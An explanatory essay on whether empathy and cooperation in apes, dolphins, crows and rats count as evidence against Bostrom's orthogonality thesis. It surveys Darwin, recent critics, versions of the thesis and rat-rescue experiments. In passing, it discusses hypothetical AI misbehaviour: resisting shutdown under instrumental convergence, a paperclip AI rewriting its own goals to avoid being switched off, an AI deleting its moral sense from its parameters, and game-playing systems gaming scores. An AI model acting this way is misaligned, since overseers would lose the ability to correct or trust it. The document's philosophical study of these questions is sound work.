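# Whether empathy and cooperation in intelligent animals count as evidence against the orthogonality thesis

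## The orthogonality thesis and the argument from animals against it

In the philosophy of artificial intelligence, the orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. If it is true, a brilliant agent could want nothing except to count grains of sand. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in 2012. Many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous now rest on it, because it implies that a machine clever enough to threaten people would not necessarily be wise enough to leave them alone.

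Some critics of the thesis argue from animal behavior. Apes, elephants, dolphins and crows are among the most intelligent animals, and observers have seen many of them help and cooperate with one another. If intelligence and kindness often occur together in such distantly related animals, the two may not be independent. Defenders of the thesis answer that these animals also care for their young, live among relatives and depend on companions, and that these facts are enough to explain the kindness.

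### What Bostrom claimed

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". In this picture, what an agent ultimately wants can't be inferred from how intelligent it is, just as how far east a town lies can't be inferred from how far north it lies. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach another goal. For someone saving money to buy a house, saving is an instrumental goal, and she would gladly stop if she were given the house.

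Bostrom deliberately defines intelligence narrowly, as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position, since the man could still be a superb planner. He likewise argues that even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understood them would act on them, an agent might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to understand them fully. So a critic who hopes to use animals to refute the thesis has to show that skill at planning brings concern for others with it, not just that some richer kind of wisdom does.

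Bostrom allows some exceptions to the thesis. A system with very low intelligence may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and a mind that wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they chose. A forum essay, *a tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, objects that writers move from this claim to a much stronger one, that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated.

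In arguments about AI risk, the orthogonality thesis is mostly used to answer the hope that a superintelligent machine would be moral. Dung describes this hope in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* If killing off humanity is immoral, a machine that intelligent should recognise it. Under the orthogonality thesis, nothing guarantees that the machine would care. Bostrom adds the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in existence and keeping their goals unchanged. Together, the two theses imply that a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has no built-in reason to spare anybody and a fairly good reason to resist being switched off. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) gives a domestic example, in which a robot that cooks for a family correctly works out that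 the family pet is nutritious. The robot has no malice, but its designers failed to give it any grasp of what the pet means to its owners.

Bostrom also considered intelligent social aliens. He wrote that a member of such a species might well show loyalty to its group and resent free-riders, because evolution tends to give social creatures these motives. An artificial mind, by contrast, "need not care intrinsically about any of those things". Cooperation among dolphins is therefore consistent with his view, and his disagreement with his critics can be about what made dolphins cooperative rather than whether they are.

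### Some terms

Prosocial behaviour is behaviour that benefits another individual, whatever its motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* gives several cases. Binti Jua, a gorilla at Brookfield Zoo in Illinois, cradled an unconscious three-year-old boy who had fallen into her enclosure and kept the other gorillas away until the keepers came. Chimpanzees remove snares and adopt orphaned infants. Concern for others is narrower, because it requires having another's welfare as a final goal. A woman who clears the snow from her neighbour's path behaves prosocially even if she only hopes to borrow his car. She shows concern if she does it because she wants him not to fall, but an observer couldn't tell which motive she had from the cleared path alone.

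Convergent evolution is the separate evolution of a similar trait in different lineages. Sharks and dolphins both have streamlined bodies, though one is a fish and the other a mammal whose ancestors walked on land. The obvious explanation is that this shape suits fast swimming. The relevant evidence is the number of independent origins, or times the trait evolved separately. More than a thousand species of bat have wings, but they inherited them from a common ancestor, so together they count as one origin.

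Kin selection is natural selection for helping relatives, who carry copies of the helper's genes. An aunt who feeds her sister's children helps pass on some of her own genes, so an inherited tendency to feed them can spread even when it leaves the aunt worse off.

AI developers shape their systems by a different process, called gradient descent. This training method adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in small steps to reduce its measured error. Each step changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The procedure itself does not involve relatives or offspring.

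A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over a rival. It is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Suppose the street is wet in the morning. If a wet street has a probability of, say, 95% after overnight rain and perhaps 5% if nothing happened, the ratio is 19, and the wet street is good evidence of rain. But if the rival hypothesis is that a street-cleaning lorry came by, which would have wetted the street just as surely, the ratio is about 1, and the wet street favours neither explanation. Kindness in chimpanzees could similarly fail to distinguish "intelligence makes animals kind" from "family life makes animals kind", if we would expect it under both hypotheses.

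### The argument in four premises

Few writers set the argument out in full, but its parts are easy enough to assemble.

1. Several clever lineages evolved their intelligence separately. (Critics object that apes, elephants and dolphins are all mammals, and may have inherited the roots of their sociability from a single ancestor that nursed its young. There would then be far fewer independent cases than there are kind species.)
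2. Animals in these lineages show empathy and cooperation. (Critics object that much of the evidence is of prosocial behaviour, and that concern for others does not follow from it.)
3. The best explanation of this pattern is that intelligence itself pulls an agent toward social values. (Critics object that kin selection, parental care and group living explain it at least as well.)
4. Artificial minds, once they are intelligent enough, will be subject to the same pull. (Critics object that AI training lacks the conditions that made animals social, which is the reply of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two well-known writers on AI risk. Some defenders of the argument answer that training on human text may copy the results anyway.)

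The conclusion is that intelligence and final goals do not vary independently, so the orthogonality thesis is false, or at least a poor guide to the machines people will build. A reader could accept all four premises and still reject the claim that the thesis is false, because a pull toward certain goals is only a tendency, and Bostrom's claim is about what is possible.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that intelligence causes empathy and cooperation. Without that claim, the first two premises only describe which animals are empathetic and cooperative, and they support no conclusion about machines. The evidence for the second premise also poses a problem for the argument. *Animal empathy reconsidered* (Newen, 2026) compares empathy in rodents, apes, canids and corvids (the crow family). Anyone who thinks that empathy comes from high intelligence has to explain why rodents show it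 too, since hardly anyone would consider a mouse as intelligent as a chimpanzee.

### Darwin and the hive-bees

A precursor of the argument appears in Charles Darwin's *The Descent of Man* (1871). Darwin thought it highly probable that any animal with well-marked social instincts "would inevitably acquire a moral sense or conscience" once its intellect had developed about as far as the human one. His account of how this happens gives intelligence a smaller role in producing morality than the sentence suggests on its own.

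Darwin's account begins with the social instincts, which lead an animal to enjoy the company of its fellows, feel some sympathy with them and do things for them. Intellect then adds memory. Suppose an animal abandons a companion in order to eat. The hunger passes and leaves only a faint impression, but the social instinct is always there, so when the animal looks back it feels the dissatisfaction that any thwarted instinct produces. Darwin identifies this feeling with conscience. Language later allows the community to express its wishes, which become a guide to conduct, and habit strengthens all of this.

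In this sequence, intellect allows an animal that already has social feelings to look back and regret having acted against them, but it does not create those feelings. Darwin suspected that pleasure in society was "an extension of the parental or filial affections", which natural selection had favoured in animals that gained by living together. He seems to have wanted to make this plainer in the second edition of *The Descent of Man* (1874), where he added parental and filial affection to his main proposition as part of what he meant by social instincts. He also thought sympathy had narrow limits. Social animals help members of their own community but not their whole species, and lions and tigers, which he took to be unsocial, sympathise only with their own young.

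Darwin thought that a social animal could have a human-sized intellect without arriving at human morality. If people grew up under exactly the conditions of hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. These imaginary people are as clever as real ones and also have consciences, but their different way of life changes the content of their morality. Darwin in effect held intelligence fixed and let values vary, much as Bostrom did 141 years later, though Darwin considered only social creatures and Bostrom considers all possible agents.

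The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected to this in 1872, writing that "a superior bee, we may feel sure, would aspire to a milder solution". The modern argument is the same: a bee that became clever enough would become gentler. Darwin replied in a note to the second edition that he doubted it, since many human societies had responded to the same population problem with female infanticide. His reply is fair, because humans are the cleverest animals we know of and their cleverness has not reliably led them to the milder solution.

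One passage in *The Descent of Man* supports Sidgwick's side more. Darwin wrote that as people gained in intellectual power and could trace the more remote consequences of their actions, their sympathies spread to people of all races, to the weak and finally to the lower animals. Intellect does seem to matter here, but it works on a sympathy that is already present, and alongside habit, instruction and example. The passage therefore gives little reason to expect the same widening in a mind that began with no sympathy.

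Drawing on modern neuroscience, Sarma and Hay divide human values in much the same way, into a mammalian part, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. The mammalian part includes attachment, playfulness and the pain of loss. Sarma and Hay see no reason to assume that a machine with human-level cognition would have goals either compatible with human ones or opposed to them. They suggest that designers who want a machine to start with something like mammalian values may have to build them in.

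### Recent versions

The philosopher Maria Sekatskaya gives one of the more careful recent statements of the argument in *Against Coercion* (November 2026), where she reasons from convergent evolution. Just as sharks and dolphins evolved the same body shape, she argues, "any sufficiently intelligent social being" is likely to adopt certain norms, because cooperation and survival depend on them. Her example is a rule against killing members of one's own group. A species without such a rule would tend to die out, so we should expect to find the rule in any social species that has lasted.

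Sekatskaya's claim is about social agents, and she does not say that intelligence alone would be enough. She expects artificial agents to converge on human-friendly values only if they live in a society of agents where cooperation continues to benefit everyone, and she holds that this natural alignment is possible if AI evolves in a way relevantly similar to how humans did. Her example is also a rule about one's own group, and people who fear intelligent machines worry that the machines would not count humans as part of their group.

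She raises a further difficulty herself. People cannot rewrite their DNA at will, but an advanced AI with control of its own servers could rewrite its own parameters, and so could delete its moral sense if that ever got in the way. She compares this to a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop people from caring about babies. Anyone with an ordinary moral sense would refuse the pill, even for a reward, and she thinks an AI might refuse its digital counterpart too, provided that it truly identified with its values and people treated it as an agent with rights. The comparison is persuasive about people because they already care about babies. By contrast, an agent that cooperates only because it benefits has an instrumental goal in Bostrom's sense, and it loses its reason to cooperate when the benefit ends. This is consistent with the orthogonality thesis. Social living would count against the thesis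 only if it made concern for others a final goal in agents of every kind, and the rule about killing group members does not show that.

*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a bolder version of the argument about artificial superintelligence (ASI). It describes cooperation as a "convergent attractor" in complex systems, meaning a state that a system settles into from many starting points. The post grants that the orthogonality thesis is logically possible and rejects it only as a prediction about superintelligent descendants of today's language models, partly because those models learn from human text. Much of the biological support comes from the work of Michael Levin, who treats a cancer cell as one that has lost its connection to the larger body and gone back to looking after itself. On this analogy, a paperclip-maximising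 machine is like a tumour, an exception to a general tendency towards cooperation.

The analogy is weak because the cells of a body are so closely related. Nearly all of them descend from one fertilised egg and carry almost identical genes, which makes them the most favourable case for kin selection in biology. The rival explanation therefore predicts their cooperation, and a machine has no such kinship with the people around it. The post lists what would change its author's mind, including experiments in which more intelligent artificial systems defect more often when they deal with other agents. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) disputes the expectation that greater capability will bring cooperation as it brought better reasoning and coding. The paper describes cooperation as a matter of how several agents manage their dependence on one another, and argues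 that developers who neglect that structure should not expect cooperation to appear by itself.

The forum essay *Alien Axiology* draws most directly on animals. It starts from convergent evolution, observes that the social and cooperative behaviour of primates and cetaceans (whales and dolphins) grows more complex as they grow more intelligent, and extends the trend to aliens and artificial general intelligence. Ants and bees are an obvious problem, since they cooperate on a huge scale with tiny brains. The essay answers that clever species also cooperate with other species, as when humans and dolphins play together. It sets aside the species that humans have driven to extinction because, it argues, most of those extinctions were unintended. Its argument about machines again appeals to prudence, since an AI that conquered its own planet might one day meet a stronger AI and would do well not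 to have a reputation for conquest.

Another short post, *a quick thought about AI alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion from nearly opposite premises. The author argues that animals routinely harm one another, and that only humans have used reason to restrain themselves, first toward other people and then toward other species. A more intelligent machine might go further, especially without animal instincts to hold it back. The author calls this "by no means a strong argument". It is also hard to reconcile with the argument from animals, because it makes humans the only species whose intelligence has led to ethical restraint, and one species cannot show a pattern across several lineages.

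In conversation with Soares, the economist Scott Sumner defended the view that agents tend to become more ethical as they become more intelligent. *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, a post written in reply, describes him as cautiously optimistic that AI will continue the pattern. The post suggests that trends in the animal kingdom would support this view, but it separates two claims that the view combines. Its author gives a probability above 90% to the claim that cooperators will dominate the future, but is much less sure that they will cooperate with humans. As a comparison, the post points to how people treat cats and chickens. It says that people mostly know the ethical case against factory farming, and that what they do about it seems to depend mainly on the cost.

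## Deciding which version of the thesis the animals could refute

Writers use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims, and a kind elephant counts differently against each of them.

- The possibility claim: a mind could exist with more or less any combination of intelligence and final goal. Bostrom defended this one in 2012.
- The independence claim: among the minds that real processes such as evolution and AI training produce, intelligence and goals have little to do with each other.
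- The training claim: the methods that developers use for advanced AI will not give it good values merely by making it more capable.

The differences are easier to see with height and basketball. A very tall person can hate basketball, even if tall people on average like the game more than short people do. We couldn't tell from either fact whether giving a child growth hormone would lead the child to love basketball, because that depends on why tall people like it.

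### What animals could show

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the effort to give AI systems the goals that people intend), interprets the possibility claim to mean that at least one agent in the whole range of possible designs has the combination in question. Examples can't easily refute a claim of this kind. Even if every clever species on Earth turned out to be kind, that wouldn't prove that a clever agent without kindness was impossible. One clever creature with no concern for others would support the claim, but only partially. An animal that cares only about its own food and safety is very different from a machine that wants paperclips, and it is weak evidence about minds much cleverer than ours.

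Psychopaths are the usual candidates for humans without social instincts. In *a tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* (2022), Sasha Cooper doubts that they qualify, because social instincts vary widely among people and Cooper knows of nobody who lacks them altogether.

To refute the possibility claim, a critic would need a reason why a clever mind without concern for others could not exist. Cooper thinks such a reason is still conceivable. Intelligence might have a causal property that fixes part of an agent's motivation, much as mass fixes gravitational pull. The law of gravity would also have looked like a wild guess before anyone discovered it. Kind animals might encourage someone to look for such a law, but only finding one would refute the possibility claim.

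Defenders of the possibility claim rely more on a thought experiment than on animals. Suppose aliens offered to pay us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would have no special trouble working out how to make many paperclips, and we would still meet our other needs, such as eating. Arbital argues that an agent could do the same reasoning without being paid, simply because it wanted paperclips. Yudkowsky and Soares agree in *Orthogonality*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that pursuing something for its own sake is almost never much harder than pursuing it as a means to something else.

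Animals matter much more to the independence claim, because evolution is one of the real processes it covers. If concern for others became more common as intelligence rose, across many lineages that evolved intelligence independently, and nothing else explained the trend, the claim would be false for evolved minds. Cooper distinguishes two patterns that would count against it: correlation, in which a trait such as kindness rises or falls with intelligence, and convergence, in which the motives of more intelligent agents become easier to predict. Convergence can be toward any motive, including a strong drive to bully others, if ravens, dolphins and apes all turned out to have one.

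Every intelligent creature we have observed evolved on the same planet, and Cooper points out that this fact can support either side. Minds from another source might be quite different, which would make animals a poor guide to them. Or perhaps only evolution, or something that closely imitates it, can produce intelligence, in which case the link between intelligence and motives could hold for machines too. Observing more animals would not tell us which of these is true.

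Refuting the independence claim would not show that clever minds are kind, either. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay influenced by the philosopher Nick Land, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible but denies that realistic competition would produce one. Its author expects the winners to be agents that value intelligence itself, because they don't have to work out again what a paperclip is whenever their picture of the physical world changes. The author stresses that this doesn't imply any love for humans. One reader objected that ants are very successful, so large numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might beat the clever ones. The reply was that ants are not competing with us to rule the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

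The training claim is about AI training, which no animal has gone through. Animals can be evidence about it only by comparison, and the comparison is good only if AI training shares whatever made those animals kind. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between evolution and AI training with a dialogue between two birds, who wonder about aliens and about a machine the aliens might create by accident. The girl-bird is less hopeful about the machine than about the aliens, because making a machine is so unlike biological evolution that it seems less likely to produce love or friendship.

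Dung mentions a comparison that favours the thesis. An AI system that plays video games will sometimes find a trick for collecting points without playing properly, such as going round in circles indefinitely. Dung notes that one could argue people and animals do something similar, which would suggest that their cleverness can also serve rather pointless ends.

### Versions between the extremes

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish a strong and a weak orthogonality thesis. The strong thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any goal in every environment, while the weak thesis requires only that each pair be compatible in at least one environment. They offer counterexamples only to the strong thesis, and they added "strong" to the title in the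 journal version, also published in 2020.

Their main example is a machine that wants only paperclips. Once it is about as intelligent as a human, it realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise as soon as it was safe. So it rewrites its own goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes. It expects this to produce more paperclips than being switched off would, and it makes the change only because it is intelligent enough to see the problem. This works only if the machine cares how others will treat it and they can at least partly see its goals.

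Social animals are in a roughly similar situation, since they depend on companions who can watch how they behave. Concern for others in such animals could count against the strong thesis if it showed that some environments rule out some goals. It wouldn't refute the weak thesis, because a solitary life is another environment. Miller and colleagues also accept that the full thesis applies to an agent so powerful that it doesn't need to care how others treat it, which is the case that most worries people who write about superintelligence.

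Arbital also distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one, but defines them differently. Its weak thesis is the possibility claim, and its strong thesis adds that an agent can want paperclips without any complication or defect beyond the difficulty of making paperclips. The strong thesis would be false if, for example, a mind could keep wanting paperclips only by being blind to their pointlessness, and that blindness made it less intelligent. The claim that animals refute "the strong orthogonality thesis" is therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows which strong thesis the writer means.

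Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, pictures an agent's goal as a point that moves whenever the agent revises it, and asks where the point could come to rest. He credits the idea to the researcher Stuart Armstrong. If the orthogonality thesis is true, most goals are possible resting points. There is only one if there is one true morality that every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey. There could also be a handful, or none if goals drift forever. With a handful, developers would have to work out which ones are good and start an AI close enough to a good one that it would settle there.

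Kind species are weak evidence that there are few resting points for final goals. An animal's motives come largely from natural selection over many generations, and a chimpanzee does not deliberately revise its final goals. Many of these species also started from a common ancestor, so even if they all developed similar motives, minds that started elsewhere might settle on different ones.

In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor rejects both Arbital's strong thesis and what she calls the diagonality thesis, that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She thinks more intelligence tends to change an agent's values without giving all agents the same ones.

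She argues that agents frame their goals in terms of what they think exists, and that cleverer agents revise those beliefs. For example, people who learn physics sometimes begin to suspect that free will is an illusion, and then are not sure how to apply the values they had before. She suggests that paperclips are a natural thing to care about at roughly human intelligence, but an increasingly odd one above it. She also observes that reflecting on morality can change how people act, citing the philosopher Peter Singer as an example. To estimate how strong the connection is, she guesses that intelligence and values are about three degrees apart, where zero would be full convergence, but she admits that it is unclear what question she is answering.

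If Taylor is right, clever animals should tend to want different things from simple ones, but they need not be kinder. Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, doubted that her view changes much in practice. As long as superintelligent machines could end up with different values, only some of which we could endorse, alignment seems as important as ever.

### The charge of equivocation

Cooper accuses writers of sliding from the possibility claim to something bolder. Philosophers call this move a motte and bailey, after a type of medieval castle whose defenders retreated under attack from a courtyard (the bailey) to a mound that was easier to defend (the motte). Cooper's motte is the possibility claim, and the "outer bailey" is the independence claim. Between them is an "inner bailey", the claim that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI and that caution is therefore wise. This is close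 to the training claim but slightly stronger.

The confusion arises easily because people who discuss statistics often take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Cooper ran two small polls asking effective altruists how they understood the thesis. In one, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that there is no relationship between intelligence and goals, or only an extremely weak one. In the other, which used different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. Because so few people voted, and a comment under one poll may have swayed the results, we can't tell which reading is more common, but both seem to be in use.

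Cooper finds the same ambiguity in *General purpose intelligence*, where Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis. Armstrong first writes that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goals, a claim about possibility. He then writes that high intelligence provides "extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have". He probably meant that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but Cooper thinks the more natural reading is that all goals are about equally likely.

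Defenders can reply that arguments about AI risk never needed the independence claim. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) sets out one such argument. It uses the orthogonality thesis only to claim that training a system to be very capable does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare. A separate premise is that giving an AI the right values is hard, or at least that developers can't be confident they have succeeded before they release it. Tarsney is not sure how much weight the whole argument deserves, partly because he thinks it is unclear whether alignment will be hard. Arbital likewise uses the thesis to support two fairly modest claims, that people could build a nice AI and that if they try and get it wrong, the AI will not become nice by itself.

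This reply is right about the careful versions of the risk argument. But the training claim is about what will actually happen, and imagining a clever paperclip maximiser isn't enough to establish it. A commenter on Cooper's essay borrows an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, that people could in principle give cars any goals, but this has almost no bearing on what goals cars will have. The commenter was criticising an argument by Yudkowsky, and another reader replied that Yudkowsky had immediately given further reasons for expecting difficulty. His case has to depend mostly on those reasons. The training claim could also be true without anything going wrong, because most developers want AI that gets along with people, and they can train for that directly instead of waiting for kindness to emerge.

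### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

Some critics attack the thesis through moral philosophy instead of biology. In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog starts from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true, which he considers about 85% likely. He argues that if pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, a mind far smarter than any human should work this out and, if fully rational, act accordingly. Such a mind would have to learn mathematics, and he sees no reason why it could grasp mathematical truths but not moral ones. He also cites a precedent in humans. Evolution shaped them to reproduce but gave them general reasoning, which let them see that indifference to pain on future Tuesdays is irrational.

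He considers the objection that some psychopaths are very clever. He replies that even psychopaths care about their own suffering, and that people often fail to do what they have most reason to do, whereas a fully rational machine would not. He gives the thesis a probability of about 50% and still puts the chance that AI will end humanity at about 8%.

Bentham's Bulldog grants that we can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser. He asks whether an agent 100,000 times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would, in practice, still think paperclips worth making. He is therefore mostly disputing the independence claim and the training claim. Kind animals would give his argument little support, because an elephant that helps a companion has presumably not discovered that suffering is objectively bad.

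An example about people helps him more. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. This is the argument from animals applied within a single species. Someone replied to the LessWrong version of Aaronson's post that knowledge helps people achieve their goals, and most people already have some moral goals. If so, intelligence improved the scientists' politics by building on moral goals they already had, much as Darwin thought intellect improved existing sympathy.

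Dung replies to arguments of this kind that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still want only paperclips. It could reconsider its goal, but it would judge any new goal by how many paperclips would result, and a moral goal would do badly by that measure. Dung compares it to someone who wants his football team to win, who has a reason not to change that goal because he might then play for the other side.

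People do seem to change their final goals, however. Dung first answers that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up after reflection. His second answer is that intelligence and final goals might be independent in AI but not in humans. Dung could therefore accept proof of a close link between intelligence and kindness in every species on Earth without changing his mind about AI.

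A more ambitious objection adds moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is motivated to do it. Häggström accepts that a paperclip maximiser would probably abandon its goal if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels the agent to obey them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, though parts of it are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism.

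Dung argues that internalism would not protect anybody. It is a view about what counts as a sincere moral judgement, and does not predict how a clever machine will behave. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it had never really judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says "is not comforting".

To undermine the thesis, Dung says, a critic has to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. For the argument from animals, this would mean showing that a creature can't become clever in some important way unless it cares about others. Dung sees some evidence against this kind of requirement in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by making actions more likely when they earn a higher score. Engineers can train a system to excel under almost any scoring rule, even a pointless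 one. He leaves open whether this also holds for the very broad abilities a superintelligence would need, and for systems that learn in other ways.

### Naming the version before citing an animal

Anyone citing an animal for or against the orthogonality thesis should first say which version of the thesis they mean. For example, someone might argue that elephants comfort one another, so the thesis is false. If they mean the possibility claim, the conclusion doesn't follow, and adding more species wouldn't help. If they mean the independence claim, the elephants are some evidence against it, and how much depends on how many times such comforting evolved and what else the comforting species have in common. If they mean the training claim, the argument also needs a premise about how AI training resembles the history of elephants.

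The same test applies to defenders of the thesis. A clever octopus that cares about nobody would support the possibility claim, but it wouldn't show that superintelligent machines will be dangerous, because that conclusion depends on the training claim.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), a harder case, calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume "an absolute separation" between intelligence and values. It argues that because perception, learning and reasoning evolved, what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may well be true of organisms, but it is compatible with Bostrom's claim about possible minds, so the argument bears on the independence claim at most. The values it finds in evolved intelligence also need not include concern for others. For example, much of what a solitary leopard learns in order to flourish is how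 to catch deer.

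## Establishing which animals show concern for others and how often it evolved

The argument from animals works only if several intelligent species really care about others and evolved that concern independently, and both points are hard to check.

### What would count as concern

The word "empathy" is often used for four kinds of behaviour. An animal may become distressed because another is, as when one baby's crying makes the others in a nursery cry. It may also console a companion that has lost a fight, help another to its own disadvantage, or share food without gaining anything by it.

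Catching another's distress doesn't show concern for others, since a baby that cries because its neighbour cries may simply be upset. Consoling is more promising, but Newen and colleagues point out that the contact also calms the consoler. Even help that leaves the helper worse off can be a rigid instinct. Monsó and Andrews note in *Animal Moral Psychologies* that ants reliably free nest-mates caught in a snare, and few people would say that an ant wants its nest-mate to be happy. A gift of food would be good evidence, provided that the giver understands what it is doing and expects nothing in return.

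Concern is the most likely explanation for helping when the helper makes a sacrifice, gives what the other animal needs, and continues even though it has an easier way to feel better. Suppose a woman on a train is sitting beside a toddler who is screaming for a lost toy. She could escape the noise by moving to another carriage, so if she stays and crawls under the seats to look for the toy, she probably cares about the child. The test can miss concern, because kind people sometimes change carriages too.

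Newen and colleagues define empathy more loosely. A candidate case requires one animal to register another's emotional state and react in a way directly related to it. They then rate the species on five dimensions. They score each ability within a dimension 0 if absent, 2 if weakly present and 4 if strongly present, and average the scores. Humans get 4 on everything. The average ratings for the four groups of animals are as follows.

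| Dimension | Rats and mice | Great apes | Dogs and wolves | Crow family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registering another's feelings | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Registering another's situation | 1.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Taking another's perspective | 0.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Behavioural flexibility | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Social coordination | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The table is weak evidence that cleverer animals are kinder. Its empathy profile includes behavioural flexibility, which covers tool use and problem-solving, so clever species get higher ratings partly for being clever. Rats also get 0 for several abilities that nobody has found in them, in some cases because hardly anyone has looked. And each group receives the highest rating for which any of its species has convincing evidence, so the profile for crows may not match any single species.

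More importantly, the ratings don't measure concern for others. Newen and colleagues include an "attitude to care for the other" in their account of full human empathy, but for animals they replace it with flexibility and social coordination, because they consider the attitude mostly inaccessible without language. This is a sensible way to compare species, but it means an animal could score high without having any concern for others. They note that psychopaths can be very good at taking another person's perspective and use that skill to do harm.

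### Rats that free their cagemates

The best-known experiment is by Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Helping a cagemate in need*. Once a day for 12 days, they put a rat in an arena with a cagemate shut inside a small restrainer, whose door the free rat could tip over with some effort. By the end, 23 of the 30 free rats were opening the door regularly, usually within minutes. Only 5 of 40 did so in the control groups, which had an empty restrainer, a restrainer with a toy rat inside, or an empty restrainer and a free cagemate behind a screen. The helpers took about a week to learn to open the door, and after that they opened it in a consistent way and no longer froze when it fell.

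Other rats could open two restrainers, one holding a cagemate and the other holding five chocolate chips. They opened the two about equally quickly, although Newen and colleagues retell the test with a hungry rat that frees her companion before going for the chocolate. The rats left some of the chocolate, and the freed companions ate an average of 1.5 chips, so the helpers gave up a fairly small amount of food.

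Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues conclude that the rats act to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat". Only the second motive would be concern for others. A free rat might also want company. To test this, the researchers changed the apparatus so that the trapped rat escaped into a separate arena, where the two could not meet. Over nearly a month, the nine rats in this test kept opening the door for a cagemate but stopped opening it when the restrainer was empty.

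In *Desire for social contact, not empathy, may explain "rescue" behavior in rats*, Silberberg, Allouch and colleagues (2014) questioned that conclusion because the nine rats had already spent 12 days in the original set-up, where opening the door brought them company. Silberberg and colleagues therefore started their own rats with the separate compartments, and these rats got slower at opening the door over the trials. When opening it led to contact, they got faster. When the experimenters separated the compartments again, the free rats kept opening the door quickly, but by then the trapped rats had lost their fear of the restrainer and often went back into it, so a free rat could have company just by staying nearby.

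This explains the order of events well, but Monsó and Andrews point out that the experiment used a sensor that opened the restrainer whenever the free rat came close, so nobody can tell how many openings were deliberate. They also argue that wanting company doesn't rule out caring. A person who frees a prisoner partly because she is lonely may still think he ought to be free.

Later experiments have not settled the dispute. Newen and colleagues cite one in which rats stopped helping when no contact followed and another in which they helped anyway. Monsó and Andrews describe several more:

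- When a rat could open a door for a companion standing in water, 90% did so, and those that had been in the water themselves were quicker. When the companion was dry, only one rat opened the door.
- Rats that could free either a soaked rat or a dry one preferred the soaked one. Mere loneliness wouldn't explain this, though some interest in the water might.
- Rats on an anti-anxiety drug stopped freeing their companions but still opened a restrainer to get chocolate. Some emotion therefore seems to drive the help, but it could be the helper's own discomfort.

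In another experiment, which resembles the case of the woman on the train, some of the free rats could escape into a dark compartment, which rats like. These rats were slower to help than rats with no way out, which suggests that part of the motive was to escape an unpleasant scene. Yet by the twelfth day every one of them was freeing its companion. Monsó and Andrews think the rats were at first too frightened to help. That is plausible, and the eventual helping is the best evidence from the rats that they want more than their own relief. But rats with no way out also had more reason to explore the restrainer, which may explain some of the difference in speed.

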